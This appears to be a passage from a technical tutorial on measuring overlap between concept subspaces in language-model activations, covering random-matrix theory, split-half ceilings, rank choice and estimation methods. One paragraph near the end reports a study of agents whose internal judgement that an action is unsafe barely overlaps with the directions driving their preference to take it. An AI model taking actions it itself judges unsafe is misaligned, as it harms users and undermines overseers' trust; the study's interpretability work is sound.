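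Confounded prompts are a more serious problem, because collecting more of them doesn't reduce the error they cause. Suppose that the prompts for six of the months come mostly from travel writing and those for the other six from business news. If the difference in topic shifts the first six means by 5 along some direction and the others by −5, it adds an error with a norm of √12 × 5, or about 17, which is nearly twice the norm of the sampling noise. The scatter within each month doesn't reflect this error, so a bound calculated from that scatter can be small even when the estimated subspace partly represents topic. Putting all twelve months into each text, as Gupta and colleagues did with weekdays, removes this source of error.

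## Two noisy estimates of the same subspace

Worst-case bounds limit how far noise can tilt an estimated subspace, while random matrix theory, which studies the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of large random matrices, predicts the typical tilt. Its predictions work well when the number of dimensions d and the number of samples n are both large and of similar size, as with 4,096 activation coordinates and 2,000 prompts. In that setting, two estimates of the same direction can easily be 60 degrees apart.

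### The spiked covariance model

Suppose activations have a variance of 1 in every direction except a few, along which a concept adds more. Statisticians call this the spiked covariance model, after a 2001 paper by Johnstone. Each of these few directions, called a spike, has a total variance ℓ greater than 1. If ℓ is 4, the concept contributes 3 and the noise contributes 1.

How accurately PCA finds a spike depends on ℓ and on the ratio c = d/n. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Joint estimation of high-dimensional spiked covariance matrices via a partially shared subspace*, give the standard result for Gaussian data. As d and n grow in proportion, the cosine of the angle between the true direction and its estimate tends to

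φ = √[(1 − c/(ℓ−1)²) / (1 + c/(ℓ−1))]

if ℓ is above 1 + √c, and to zero otherwise.

For d = 4,096 and n = 2,000, c is 2.05 and the threshold is 2.43. Below the threshold, PCA still returns a leading direction, but it is nearly perpendicular to the true one. PCA needs more than d/(ℓ−1)² prompts to recover any part of the spike's direction. That is 455 prompts for a variance of 4, 4,096 for a variance of 2, and about 410,000 for a variance of 1.1.

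PCA's eigenvalues are also too high. Noise alone produces values up to (1 + √c)², which is 5.9 here, although the true variance is 1. A spike above the threshold appears at ℓ + cℓ/(ℓ−1), so a variance of 4 looks like 6.7. We can invert this formula to estimate the true variance from the observed one.

### Why the cosines multiply

Yoon and colleagues extend the result to two independent samples, which may have different sizes and different spikes. The cosine between the two estimated directions tends to

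φ_A · φ_B · (cosine between the true directions),

with one shrinkage factor φ for each sample.

This is because each estimate is the sum of a part along its true direction and a noise part. The noise part points in a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, so it is almost perpendicular to the true directions and to the other estimate's noise. Almost all of the dot product therefore comes from the two true parts, whose lengths are φ_A and φ_B.

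The table applies this to one unchanged direction that has the same variance in both samples, again with d = 4,096 and n = 2,000 in each:

| True variance | Observed eigenvalue | Angle between estimate and truth | Angle between two estimates | Projection overlap of two estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.9 | 90° | 90° | 0 |
| 3 | 6.1 | 61° | 76° | 0.06 |
| 4 | 6.7 | 47° | 63° | 0.21 |
| 10 | 12.3 | 27° | 37° | 0.63 |
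| 50 | 52.1 | 12° | 16° | 0.92 |

Two estimates that are each 27 degrees from the truth are typically 37 degrees apart, compared with 54 in the worst case.

An overlap of 0.21 is more than 800 times the chance value for two lines, but someone who compared it with 1 would conclude that most of the direction had changed. Raising the overlap to 0.9 would take about 34,000 prompts in each sample.

With several directions, the result also depends on how the variance is spread within the subspace. For example, the same plane at two layers might have variances of 10 and 4 along two perpendicular axes. If each axis has the same variance at both layers, the cosines of the two principal angles are 0.79 and 0.46, and the projection overlap is 0.42. If the axes swap variances at the second layer, both cosines are 0.60 and the overlap is 0.36.

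### Counting shared directions

The two estimates of a direction have a cosine below 1 even when the direction is perfectly shared, so Yoon and colleagues count the principal angles whose cosine exceeds a cutoff below 1. To set the cutoff, they take the smallest shrinkage factor among the shared directions in each sample and multiply the two. They prove that, for large samples, the cosines for shared directions are at least as large as this product.

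The difficulty is that the cutoff depends on which directions are shared, which is what the method is supposed to find. It therefore alternates between two steps:

1. Compute the cutoff from the weakest spike in each sample, and count the cosines above it. Call this count r.
2. Add the projection matrices of the two estimated subspaces and take the r leading eigenvectors of the sum as the shared subspace. In each sample, find the r spikes that lie closest to it.
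3. Recompute the cutoff from the weakest of these spikes, and repeat until the selection stops changing.

In simulations with 1,000 dimensions, samples of 250 and 1,000, and five shared directions, the average count was between 4.85 and 4.96. With 200 dimensions and samples of 50 and 200, it fell to about 3 when the shared directions were not the strongest ones. When the samples shared no directions, the count was almost always zero, while two of the three competing methods reported at least seven shared directions.

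Observed cosines fluctuate around their limits, so the cosine for a shared direction can fall just below the cutoff. Yoon and colleagues tried lowering the cutoff slightly, which corrected an undercount in one simulation but caused an overcount in another.

The method also assumes that directions specific to one sample align less well than the weakest shared direction. Suppose the weakest shared direction has a variance of 4 in both samples, which puts the cutoff at 0.46. If two directions with a variance of 10 are really 50 degrees apart, the cosine between their estimates would be about 0.51, so the method would count them as shared. Yoon and colleagues argue that the assumption is natural because unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions. That argument is weaker for language models, where the directions for unrelated concepts often partly align with the same high-variance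 directions.

### Testing for one underlying covariance

A decade earlier, *On the overlaps between eigenvectors of correlated random matrices* (Bun, Bouchaud and Potters, 2016) derived the average squared cosine between eigenvectors of two independent samples with the same true covariance matrix. The result covers all the eigenvectors, including those without a distinct spike. It depends only on the observed eigenvalues, so a researcher can calculate the expected match without knowing the true matrix. If the measured match differs from this prediction by more than chance allows, noise alone cannot explain the difference.

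Bun and colleagues tested the prediction on the daily returns of 300 US stocks, comparing 2004–2008 with 2008–2013. From each period, they repeatedly drew 600 of the 1,200 trading days. The prediction was fairly accurate for most eigenvectors but failed for those with the largest eigenvalues. They think these directions, which describe movements of the whole market or large parts of it, really changed over time.

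We can do a simple version of this test for a single spike. If the leading eigenvalue at both layers is 12.3 times the noise variance, the true variance is about 10 times the noise variance, and an unchanged direction should give an observed angle of about 37 degrees. An observed angle of 60 degrees would then correspond to a true angle of about 51 degrees.

A formal significance test for whole subspaces is harder. Silin and Fan (2020) explain in *Hypothesis testing for eigenspaces of covariance matrix* that the classical tests assume a fixed number of dimensions and an unlimited sample. Most later results needed n to be much larger than d³, which for d = 4,096 means far more than 69 billion prompts. Silin and Fan weaken this requirement and do not assume Gaussian data. But their null hypothesis is that the two subspaces are exactly equal, and with enough data a test can reject that even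 when the tilt between them is too small to matter. For most questions about concept subspaces, the size of the difference is more useful than the result of such a test.

### Split-half overlap as a ceiling

The formulas above assume that noise has equal variance in every direction, which is rarely true of activations. We can avoid them by measuring directly how well an estimate reproduces. The split-half overlap is the overlap between two estimates of one concept subspace made from separate halves of the data. To compare layers A and B:

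1. Split the prompts at random into two halves, using the same split at both layers.
2. Estimate the subspace from each half at each layer, repeating every step from centring onwards.
3. Compute the overlap between the two halves within each layer. Call these r_A and r_B.
4. Compute the overlap between the first half at layer A and the second half at layer B, then the reverse, and average the two.
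5. Repeat for many random splits and average each quantity.
6. Divide the average from step 4 by √(r_A · r_B).

In the spiked model, √(r_A · r_B) is the highest overlap we can expect between two layers when the ranks are equal. This follows from applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the lists of squared shrinkage factors, since the dot product of two lists of numbers is at most the product of their Euclidean lengths.

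*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) uses the same ceiling to compare the internal geometry of small language models. If one model's measurements repeat with a correlation of 0.80 and another's with 0.90, the expected correlation between the two models is at most 0.85. The paper always reports the corrected value next to the raw one and treats a corrected value above 1 as a sign that the assumptions have failed.

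The correction can change a conclusion. The persona subspaces discussed earlier have an average overlap of 0.513 between domains. If the split-half overlap within each domain were 0.95 at the same sample size, the corrected value would be 0.54. If the split-half overlap were 0.6, the corrected value would be 0.86, and the domains would seem to share most of the subspace.

The corrected value can fall below 1 even when the two subspaces are identical. For the plane whose axes swap variances between layers, the split-half overlap is 0.42 at each layer and the overlap between layers is 0.36, so the corrected value is 0.87 although the plane is the same at both layers.

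A low ceiling also makes the correction unreliable, because dividing by a small number magnifies any error. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026), a study of attention heads, classes an effect as unresolvable if its split-half correlation is below 0.3. It does not treat a weak correlation between such an effect and another quantity as evidence that the two are unrelated. The threshold may not suit subspace overlap, but the same caution applies.

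All the overlaps must come from samples of the same size. Suppose there are 4,000 prompts, and a direction with a variance of 4 turns by 30 degrees between layers, so the true overlap is 0.75. Estimates from all 4,000 prompts overlap by about 0.33, but the split-half ceiling is 0.21, so the "corrected" value is 1.55. Comparing halves with halves gives an overlap of 0.16, and dividing that by 0.21 gives the correct 0.75 when the values aren't rounded first. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* combines half-sample reliabilities with full-sample correlations, so it describes its corrected values as a diagnostic only.

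For ordinary correlations, the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), converts a half-sample reliability r to a full-sample one, so 0.60 becomes 0.75. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) uses it to study how irrelevant context changes the answers of language models. The formula doesn't hold for projection overlap in general. In the example with 4,000 prompts, it gives 0.35 from the split-half overlap of 0.21, but the correct full-sample value is 0.44.

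### Bootstrapping over prompts

A bootstrap estimates how much a score depends on the particular prompts. It draws a sample of the same size from the original prompts with replacement, recomputes the score, and repeats this many times. The prompts should be split first and then resampled within each half, because otherwise copies of the same prompt can end up in both halves and raise the overlap.

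With many dimensions, the bootstrap can fail. El Karoui and Purdom (2016), in *The bootstrap, covariance matrices and PCA in moderate and high-dimensions*, tested it on the largest eigenvalue of simulated data with half as many dimensions as samples. When there was no spike, the bootstrap overestimated the eigenvalue's variance by a factor of up to 60. With a spike of 3.1, well above the threshold of 1.7, the estimate was about 2.2 times too high. The bootstrap became accurate only when the largest eigenvalues were far above the rest.

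One problem with the bootstrap is that it repeats prompts. In a bootstrap sample of 2,000 prompts, about seven of the originals typically appear five times or more. In 4,096 dimensions, five copies of a prompt add a variance of about 10 along the direction of that prompt's noise, so this direction can displace a real spike of 10 from the leading components.

Drawing prompts without replacement, as Bun and colleagues did with trading days, avoids these false spikes. But draws from the same pool share many prompts, so the spread of the scores can understate the uncertainty. Averaging the activations for each concept value before estimating the subspace also helps with the spikes, because a repeated prompt is then only one of many in its average. The bootstrap still adds noise to these averages, so the resampled overlaps tend to be lower than the original, and their spread is more informative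 than their mean.

### Correlated prompts and heavy tails

Prompts are often not independent. Suppose a researcher makes 2,000 prompts by inserting 50 words into each of 40 templates. A random split puts prompts from every template into both halves, so the two estimates share template-specific errors. The split-half overlap is then too high and understates the error that new templates would reveal. Assigning all prompts from a template to the same half solves this problem. Excerpts from one document can be kept together for the same reason.

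Correlation between samples also makes the theoretical formulas predict too much overlap. For the US stocks, Bun and colleagues got a better fit by treating 600 days as about 545 independent ones. In *Cleaning large Correlation Matrices* (2016), a review by the same three researchers, a similar adjustment for Japanese stocks amounts to discarding a sixth of the data. Even then, the predicted overlaps for Japan differed significantly from the measured ones.

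Non-Gaussian noise can have a much larger effect. In one of El Karoui and Purdom's simulations, the samples varied greatly in norm, so a few very large ones dominated the covariance matrix. There was no spike and the true variance was 1, but the largest eigenvalue was about 16, compared with 2.9 for Gaussian data. Applying the Gaussian formula to 16 would wrongly imply a strong spike and a small estimation error. Split-half overlap is safer because an extreme activation falls into only one half, so a direction that depends on it will not reproduce in the other.

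### The same prompts at both layers

Researchers usually run each prompt once and save its activations at every layer. If they then use all the prompts to estimate the subspace at both layers, the two estimates share any noise that the residual stream carries from the earlier layer to the later one.

Pacco and Ros (2023), in *Overlaps between eigenvectors of spiked, correlated random matrices*, calculate the effect for pairs of noisy symmetric matrices. In the simplest case, the same true direction is present at equal strength in both matrices. Let s be one minus the squared cosine between each estimate and the truth, and let ρ be the fraction of the noise variance that the matrices share. Their formula for the squared cosine between the two estimates then reduces to

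((1 − s) / (1 − ρs))².

If s is 0.5, the result is 0.25 for independent noise, 0.44 if half of the noise variance is shared, and 0.83 if 90% is shared. If the noise is identical, the result is 1, however inaccurate the estimates are.

Shared noise can make unrelated directions look similar. The error in an estimated concept direction is roughly an average of the prompts' noise, weighted by how strongly each prompt expresses the concept. If both layers have the same prompts, concept values and noise, the two estimates tilt in nearly the same direction.

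Suppose that a concept has a variance of 4 at both layers, that its directions at the two layers are perpendicular, and that all the noise carries over unchanged. With 2,000 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, the spiked model gives an angle of about 66 degrees between the estimates, almost the same as the 63 degrees for a single unchanged direction estimated from separate prompts. Dividing by the split-half ceiling makes the error worse, because it gives a corrected overlap of about 0.78 when the true overlap is 0.

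This is why step 4 of the procedure compares opposite halves. The difference between same-half and opposite-half scores also shows how much the shared noise raises agreement. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* makes this comparison for two small open models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-3B, and finds that using the same sentences raises their agreement by only 0.035. The increase may be much larger for two layers of one model, because they share a residual stream.

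## How the number of dimensions changes the verdict

Every score so far depends on the rank k, which the researcher has to choose. Keeping too many or too few dimensions can make one unchanged plane look like two largely different ones.

### Padding and truncation

Suppose a concept occupies the same plane at two layers, with d = 4,096, and a researcher keeps ten dimensions at each layer. The other eight dimensions at each layer come from noise and are unrelated between the layers. Two of the principal angles are then zero, and the other eight are at least about 85 degrees. The sum Σcos² θᵢ is about 2, so the projection overlap is about 2/10 = 0.2, although the overlap of the two planes is 1.0.

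Comparing the score with chance doesn't reveal the problem, because 0.2 is still about 80 times the expected overlap of 10/4,096. Multiplying the overlap by k is more informative. At both rank 2 and rank 10, the product is 2, which is the number of dimensions the layers share.

Padding can also raise the score. If the eight extra directions carry the topic of the prompt and are the same at both layers, the padded subspaces would have an overlap of 0.8 even if the two concept planes were at right angles to each other.

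*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* contains a real case of the first kind. When the study lowers its cutoff for how often a dictionary vector must be active from 20% of tokens to 10%, more vectors qualify and the layers look less alike, but they still fall into the same early, middle and late groups.

The opposite error, truncation, is easy to make with circles. PCA can return any axes in a circle's plane, so a researcher who keeps only one dimension gets an arbitrary line in that plane. The angle between two such lines from the same plane is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 90 degrees. Their squared cosine averages 0.5, but it is below 0.25 in a third of cases and above 0.75 in another third. Keeping a second dimension recovers the whole plane each time, which raises the overlap to 1.0.

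The same thing can happen in the middle of a list of components. For example, the circles that Engels and colleagues found usually lay in the second and third components. For such a circle, if nothing changes between two layers, the expected overlap is 1.0 at rank 1, 0.75 at rank 2 and 1.0 again at rank 3.

### What happens to each score as k grows

Let Aₖ and Bₖ be the spans of the first k principal components at two layers. Aₖ lies inside Aₖ₊₁ and Bₖ lies inside Bₖ₊₁, so every pair of vectors available at rank k is still available at rank k + 1. The smallest principal angle between the two subspaces therefore shrinks or stays the same as k grows.

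Projection overlap is the sum S of the squared entries of M = AᵀB, divided by k. Adding one direction to each basis adds a row and a column to M and leaves the other entries unchanged, so S cannot fall either. But k grows too. If S increases by g, the overlap changes by

(S + g)/(k + 1) − S/k = (g − S/k)/(k + 1).

The overlap rises if g is larger than the current overlap and falls if it is smaller. In the padding example, g is close to zero after the second dimension, so the overlap falls. The overlap rises when two layers share a plane but one has more variance along e₁ and the other has more along e₂. It is then 0 at rank 1 and 1 at rank 2. The mean cosine and the largest angle can also rise or fall.

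The proof applies to PCA and SVD, where increasing k adds a direction and keeps the earlier ones. Methods that train a new subspace for each rank may not produce nested subspaces, so even the smallest angle can grow as k increases.

A paper that reports only the smallest angle tends to find more sharing if it keeps more dimensions. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, the subspaces for arithmetic concepts have a median rank of 9 but a mean of 18.3, because a few are very large. The study's uniform null accounts for rank but not for strong directions that many concepts share, which a larger subspace is more likely to include.

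*Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* uses the same number of dimensions before and after training. Training on natural images increased the smallest angle between the subspaces for number and proportion in all 12 image-recognition networks, and a change in the number of dimensions cannot explain this increase. The angles might still be smaller with another component.

If a paper reports only projection overlap, a low value may come from padding. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the six pairs of domains have overlaps between 0.479 and 0.545 at rank 4. The overlaps at ranks 1 to 3 would help show whether the two subspaces in each pair share a plane or are tilted from each other in all four directions.

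### Rules for choosing k

The effect of each rule is easiest to see when the same plane has different amounts of noise at two layers. Take the earlier example of twelve months on a circle, with 50 prompts for each month and true singular values of 30 and 30. At the noisy layer, every coordinate varies with a standard deviation of 1. At the quiet layer, it is a quarter of that. If the prompts at the two layers are independent, the rules give approximately these results:

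| Rule | k at the noisy layer | k at the quiet layer | Projection overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of the variance | 10 | 2 | 0.91 or 0.18 |
| Permutation threshold | 2 | 2 | 0.91 |
| Cross-validation | 2 | 2 | 0.91 |
| Number of classes minus one | 11 | 11 | 0.17 |
| Fixed in advance at 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.46 |

The two overlaps in the first row come from dividing by the smaller and the larger rank.

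**Share of variance.** This rule keeps enough dimensions to reach a set share of the total variance. Noise adds to that total, so the rule keeps more dimensions at noisier layers, and most of the extra ones are noise. It keeps fewer when one direction dominates. If one direction has 96% of the variance, a 95% rule keeps only that direction, even if the concept lies elsewhere.

*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* shuffles the labels to set a permutation threshold, which tests whether a direction is detectable, regardless of its importance. A weak direction can pass at a layer with little noise and fail at a noisier one, and more directions pass as the number of prompts grows. Very high variance along an irrelevant direction raises the threshold, because the shuffled means differ most by chance along that direction.

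**Cross-validation.** Dixon, Merrick and colleagues used this rule on recordings from the motor cortex of two monkeys in *Hybrid dedicated and distributed coding in PMd/M1 provides separation and interaction* (2021). They fitted PCA to all trials except one, hid one neuron in the remaining trial, and used the components to predict its activity from the other neurons. They then chose the number of components with the smallest total error. Hiding a neuron is essential because, if they had projected the whole held-out trial onto the components, the error could only have fallen as components were added.

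Dixon and colleagues found that the best k was about 3 to 5, so they used 4 throughout. They rejected a 90%-variance rule because it could include noisy components. Their method tends to give low estimates, and other studies of these brain areas report 4 to 16 dimensions. At noisy layers, cross-validation will tend to drop weak but real directions. For class means, a researcher could estimate the means from half of the prompts, keep k directions, and measure how well the result predicts the means in the other half.

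**Number of classes minus one.** This limit doesn't depend on the noise or the spectrum, so it is the same at every layer. If the concept needs fewer dimensions, the remaining ones fit noise, as with the nine extra dimensions for the months. This is less of a problem when there are few classes. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) applies the limit to the options in multiple-choice questions and finds an average angle of about 88.7 degrees between random subspaces. The formula for the mean cosine gives the same figure for rank 3, the limit for four options.

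The number of classes can depend on how researchers filter the data. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* uses only values with at least 30 correctly solved problems. The sum of two numbers from 0 to 99 has 199 possible values, but this filter removes 58 to 78 of them, depending on the model. The highest possible rank is therefore between 120 and 140. With a minimum of 50 problems, it would be between 73 and 100.

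**Best causal effect.** A researcher can also choose the subspace that most reliably changes the model's answer when its contents are swapped between prompts. Feucht and colleagues compare subspaces chosen this way across calendar and arithmetic tasks. The mean cosine between the answer subspaces rises around layers 16 to 20, well above the mean for random pairs of rank-16 subspaces. This rule can ignore a high-variance direction if it has no effect on the answer. But the effect of a swap depends on what later layers do with the activations, so the best rank can change between layers even if the concept's subspace does not.

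Riemenschneider and Frank fix the rank in advance, keeping eight dimensions for the answers in each of their two artificial languages. A fixed rank gives every comparison the same chance level under the uniform null, which makes the scores easier to compare. But the same rank can add noise at one layer and cut off part of the concept at another. Punglia and colleagues check for this by repeating one of their measurements with 10, 20 and 100 dimensions.

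### A worked case: keeping 98%

In-context learning is a language model's ability to infer a task from examples in its prompt. For *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3-8B twelve examples of a relation, such as countries and their capitals, followed by a new query. They did this for 34 relations and recorded the activations at the query token in layer 30.

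They then computed the cross-covariance between these activations and vectors that represent the correct answers. This matrix shows how each activation coordinate varies with each answer coordinate. Its SVD gives directions in activation space, and they kept the fewest directions whose squared singular values add up to at least 98% of the total.

This rule gave 68 to 74 dimensions as the number of examples in the prompt varied from 2 to 12. When Tang and colleagues used more prompts to estimate the subspace, the rank fell from 69 to 61 and then levelled off. They attribute the fall to noise, because small samples leave spurious directions within the 98%. If two estimates shared 61 directions and each had eight unrelated ones, their overlap would be 61/69, or 0.88, which is a mild effect compared with the example of the months.

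The rank varied more between models and tasks. The same cutoff kept 45 dimensions in Qwen2.5-7B, and 92 in Llama-3-8B when the task was translating English words into French or Spanish. Even if the 73-dimensional subspace in the main experiment lay entirely inside the 92-dimensional one, dividing by the larger rank would give an overlap of only 0.79.

These ranks are also larger than the concepts seem to require. The means for 34 relations span at most 33 dimensions, so at least 40 of the 73 must describe something else. The choice between French and Spanish needs only one dimension. Much of the rest probably describes which word is the answer, since the method uses a vector for each answer. An overlap between two such subspaces would partly measure whether the tasks have similar answers.

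Tang and colleagues showed by intervention that the 73 dimensions affect the model's accuracy. They took prompts whose examples no longer followed a consistent relation and copied in activations from intact prompts. Copying only the 73-dimensional part raised accuracy from 40.0% to 60.5%, compared with 65.5% for the whole activation. Copying only the other 4,023 dimensions had no effect. This is good evidence that the subspace contains most of what the model needs for the task, but a smaller one might do as well. Tang and colleagues say that the data do not determine a single true rank.

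They also applied the 98% rule separately at each layer. Swapping the subspace between prompts began to work at later layers than swapping the whole activation, and the subspace contained a larger share of the activation's length at later layers. They conclude that the model gradually concentrates the task into a few directions. But if the rule keeps more directions at later layers, that alone could produce part of both trends. Repeating the analysis with the same k at every layer would separate the two explanations.

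### Overlap curves

Because no rule for choosing k suits every layer, it is safest to plot the overlap for a range of k. The plot should also show the split-half overlap and the random-subspace null at each k, since both change with k. The overlap between layers should be computed from opposite halves of the prompts, as in the split-half procedure.

For an example, suppose that a concept has four real directions at each of two layers. Two of them have a variance of 50 and span a plane that the layers share. The other two have a variance of 10 and differ between the layers. With noise of variance 1, 4,096 dimensions and 2,000 prompts in each half, the spiked model gives these approximate values:

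| k | Between layers | Split-half | Ratio | Uniform null |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 1.0 | 0.0002 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1.0 | 0.0005 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.001 |
| 8 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.002 |
| 16 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.004 |

At k = 1, the overlap between layers and the split-half overlap are both low because the first component is an arbitrary line in the plane. Both reach 0.92 at k = 2, so the layers match as closely as two estimates from the same layer. At k = 4, the overlap between layers falls by half while the split-half overlap falls only to 0.78, so the added directions are mostly real but differ between the layers. Beyond k = 4, both overlaps halve each time k doubles, as expected if the extra directions are padding.

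The ratio hardly changes beyond k = 4 because padding lowers both overlaps by the same factor. The ratio is above 0.5, the true overlap of the four directions, because the shared plane is easier to estimate than the rest. With real activations, the plot should also include a covariance-matched null.

*Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (2026) uses such curves to compare the first-layer weights of small networks trained from different random starting points. In one group of networks, the overlap follows k/d at every rank, as expected for unrelated subspaces. In another, only the leading direction agrees. In a third, the overlap stays high over a range of k, which indicates a shared subspace with several dimensions.

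Curves of this kind are rare in work on language models. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) comes close by plotting full lists of principal angles next to those for random subspaces of the same dimension. But its subspaces come from tables of the model's output scores, with one axis per text, not from its activations.

The closest example for the residual stream is a study of agents, which are language models that take actions through software tools. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, compare the directions that most affect a model's judgement that an action is unsafe with those that most affect its preference for taking the action. They define the overlap between the two subspaces and the split-half overlap of each at ranks 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, but their tables of overlaps cover only rank 16:

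| Model | Judgement, split-half | Action, split-half | Judgement against action | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.529 | 0.546 | 0.019 | 0.003 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.473 | 0.474 | 0.047 | 0.003 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.498 | 0.421 | 0.017 | 0.003 |

Unstable estimates cannot explain the low overlap between judgement and action, because dividing the overlap by the split-half ceiling still gives only 0.03 for Qwen, 0.10 for Gemma and 0.04 for Mistral. However, each half has only about 20 examples per tool, so a 16-dimensional subspace keeps most of the directions in the sample, and many of them may be noise.

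For Qwen, an overlap of 0.019 at rank 16 adds up to about 0.3 of a dimension. That could come entirely from the two leading directions, if they were 57 degrees apart. The overlap at rank 1 would then be 0.3, about sixteen times the figure in the table. It could also come from many weak alignments spread over all 16 dimensions, in which case the overlap at rank 1 could be close to zero.

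## How the estimation method changes the verdict

Two subspaces of the same rank, fitted to the same prompts at the same layer, can be far apart if researchers estimated them by different methods. The methods can find different directions because some look for where a concept's values lie in activation space, some for the directions from which a classifier can best read the concept, and some for the part of an activation that controls the model's output.

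### What each method optimises

| Method | What it optimises | Span at full rank |
|---|---|---|
| PCA of class means | variance of the class means | differences between class means |
| Covariance with labels | covariance between activations and class labels | differences between class means |
| LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) | smallest change that hides the concept from every linear classifier | differences between class means |
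| Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) | variance between classes relative to variance within them | those differences, multiplied by the inverse within-class covariance |
| Logistic regression | probability given to the correct labels | no general formula |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | effect on the model's output when the subspace's contents are replaced | no general formula |

To see why the first three spans are the same, let μⱼ be the mean activation for class j, pⱼ the share of prompts in that class, and μ the overall mean. PCA of the class means spans all the differences between those means if we keep every direction of non-zero variance.

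For the second method, we represent each label as a list of zeros with a single 1 in the position of the correct class. *LEACE* (2023) shows that the covariance between the activation and entry j of this list is pⱼ(μⱼ − μ). Multiplying the vectors μⱼ − μ by pⱼ changes their lengths but not their span.

LEACE first whitens the activations, which means changing coordinates so that the activations have equal variance in every direction. It then projects them onto the span of the whitened covariance vectors, reverses the whitening and subtracts the result from the original activations. Reversing the whitening restores the original covariance vectors, so whatever LEACE subtracts lies in the span of the mean differences.

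LDA finds directions v that satisfy S_W⁻¹S_B v = λv, where S_W is the covariance within classes and S_B is the sum over classes of pⱼ(μⱼ − μ)(μⱼ − μ)ᵀ. For any v, S_B v is a combination of the vectors μⱼ − μ, so every solution with non-zero λ is S_W⁻¹ times such a combination. With two classes, the only such direction is S_W⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂). *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that this direction matches the mean difference if the variance within classes is the same in all directions.

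The first three methods agree only at full rank. Label covariance gives less weight to rare classes than PCA of the means does, so the two can keep different parts of the span when a researcher keeps fewer directions.

### Two directions from identical data

Suppose two classes have a mean difference of (1, 1), and the variance within each class is 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The mean-based methods return (1, 1). LDA returns (0.01, 1), because it divides each coordinate by its variance. The angle between these directions is about 44 degrees, and their projection overlap is 0.51. With a mean difference of (10, 1), the angle would be 79 degrees.

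Both answers are correct for their own purpose. If the classes are Gaussian and equally common, a classifier that uses the direction (1, 1) is right 54% of the time, and one that uses (0.01, 1) is right 69% of the time. But the class means differ along (1, 1).

LDA can give weight to a coordinate that is unrelated to the concept. Suppose the concept shifts only the first of two coordinates, and the noise in each has variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9 between them. LDA returns the direction (1, −0.9), because subtracting the second coordinate cancels most of the noise in the first.

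Researchers often add a constant to the diagonal of S_W to make it invertible, as *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) treats the resulting directions as a family that runs from LDA at small constants to the plain mean difference at large ones. In the first example, adding 100 to the diagonal reduces the angle to the mean difference from 44 to 18 degrees. Two papers that both report "LDA directions" may therefore have measured quite different directions.

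The constant matters most when there are fewer prompts than dimensions. With 2,000 prompts in 4,096 dimensions, the estimated variance within classes is exactly zero along more than 2,000 directions. As the constant shrinks, LDA comes to rely entirely on the part of the mean difference that lies in those directions, where the training classes seem perfectly separated.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* also notes that, for Gaussian classes with the same covariance, logistic regression gives the LDA direction if there is enough data. Real estimates can be far from that limit. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of how language models handle instructions of different priority, three methods each gave a direction in Llama-3.1-8B that separated the classes cleanly. The average absolute cosine was 0.022 between the mean difference and its covariance-adjusted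 version, and 0.069 between the mean difference and logistic regression, compared with about 0.012 for random lines. Even the covariance-adjusted direction and logistic regression, which should agree in theory, averaged only 0.296, equivalent to 73 degrees.

### What principal angles miss

An orthogonal projection maps each activation to the nearest point in a subspace, so the subspace completely determines the projection. LEACE generally uses an oblique projection, which moves activations in directions that aren't perpendicular to the subspace. Two projections can map onto the same subspace, so that every principal angle is zero, but extract different information from the activations.

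We can write any projection that extracts a concept as ABᵀ, where BᵀA = I. The columns of A span the part that the projection extracts, and the columns of B determine how much it extracts from a given activation. For an orthogonal projection, A and B have the same span. For LEACE, A spans the mean differences and B spans the LDA directions. (LEACE whitens with the total covariance instead of the within-class covariance, but this does not change the span of B.)

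In the 44-degree example, consider an activation that differs from the overall mean by (10, 0), which is one standard deviation of ordinary noise. Erasing the concept with an orthogonal projection subtracts (5, 5) and leaves (5, −5). LEACE subtracts only about (0.1, 0.1) and leaves (9.9, −0.1). Both methods subtract a multiple of (1, 1) and make the class means equal, but the orthogonal projection removes much more of the unrelated variation.

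*LEACE* tests the difference by erasing part-of-speech information, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from the input to every layer of LLaMA-7B. The original model needs 0.69 bits per byte of text (lower is better), and erasing random subspaces of the same rank leaves this unchanged. Erasure with LEACE raises it to 1.73. An orthogonal projection based on label covariance raises it to 3.24, which is worse than the 2.90 for guessing from word-piece frequencies alone. The slant of LEACE's projection may not explain the whole gap, because the orthogonal version also removes part of the overall mean, and an erasure at one layer changes the activations at the next.

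Whether the slant matters depends on whether the classifier is retrained after the projection. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves that if two projections erase the same subspace, a linear classifier retrained without regularisation makes the same predictions after either one. A model with fixed weights generally makes different predictions. The paper's method, SPLICE, erases the same subspace as LEACE but chooses the slant to keep the covariance between the activations and a second label exactly the same.

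Comparing oblique projections between layers requires two lists of principal angles, one for the A matrices and one for the B matrices.

### Five methods on text and speech

Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, compared all the methods in the first table except DAS. They split each activation into the part that a method extracts and the remainder, trained linear classifiers on both, and measured four quantities:

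- **Retention** is the accuracy for the concept on the extracted part.
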